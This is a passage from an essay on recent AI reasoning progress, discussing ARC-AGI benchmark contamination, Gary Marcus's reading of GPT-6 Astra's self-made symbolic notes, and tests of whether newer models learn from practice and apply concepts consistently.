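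The contribution of practice on similar problems is the hardest to measure. According to *ARC Prize 2025 refinement loops drive AI reasoning progress* (2025), models that received ARC grids as digits used the right colours in their reasoning even though nobody had told them which digit meant which colour. They had probably seen many ARC puzzles in training. Their later scores still have some value because the test puzzles were new, but such training makes the scores a worse guide to performance on unrelated tasks. ARC-AGI-3 was less exposed to this problem when it appeared in March, but by November developers had had eight months to train on similar games.

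Whether all this counts as a new training paradigm depends on how the old one is defined. If it was next-word prediction alone, critics were right that it wasn't enough, at least at the scale developers had reached. But the leading models still belong to the old paradigm if it was training one large neural network on as much text and as many tasks as possible, and they have done much better than many critics expected.

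Marcus disagrees with part of that. During the ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-6 Astra invented a compact notation for its notes. One entry, "P=(24,20), empty, facing west", gave the player's position, what it was carrying (nothing) and the direction it faced. Other notes contained the rules of a game and planned sequences of moves. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls this "extraordinarily" vindicating, because he has argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world.

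Marcus has a good case that such models are useful. But he had also wanted people to program some of the rules into the system, and in these games the network worked out the rules and wrote the symbols itself. That is closer to what supporters of the current approach would predict. Marcus says the key question now is how robust this ability is. One test would be to change a game's symbols or controls after the network has learned the rules, and see whether it updates its notes or keeps following the old ones.

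The error rates from the older brittleness tests also can't be assumed to hold for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, because PotARCin used models such as GPT-5.4 and *Brittlebench* used Claude Opus 4.5. The nearest comparison on models released since September 2026 is a test of learning from practice. In an earlier experiment, Epoch AI had Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 play a complicated board game up to 30 times while taking notes, and they didn't improve. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Claude Fable 5.2 and two Gemini 4 models improved substantially over ten games.

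This result is encouraging because poor learning from experience was one of Sutskever's main complaints, and earlier models had shown almost no improvement in the same setting. But it doesn't show whether the new models apply a familiar concept consistently. To test that, researchers would need to give them the original rhyme-scheme, rewording and moral-consistency tasks with new examples, and count contradictions as well as correct answers.
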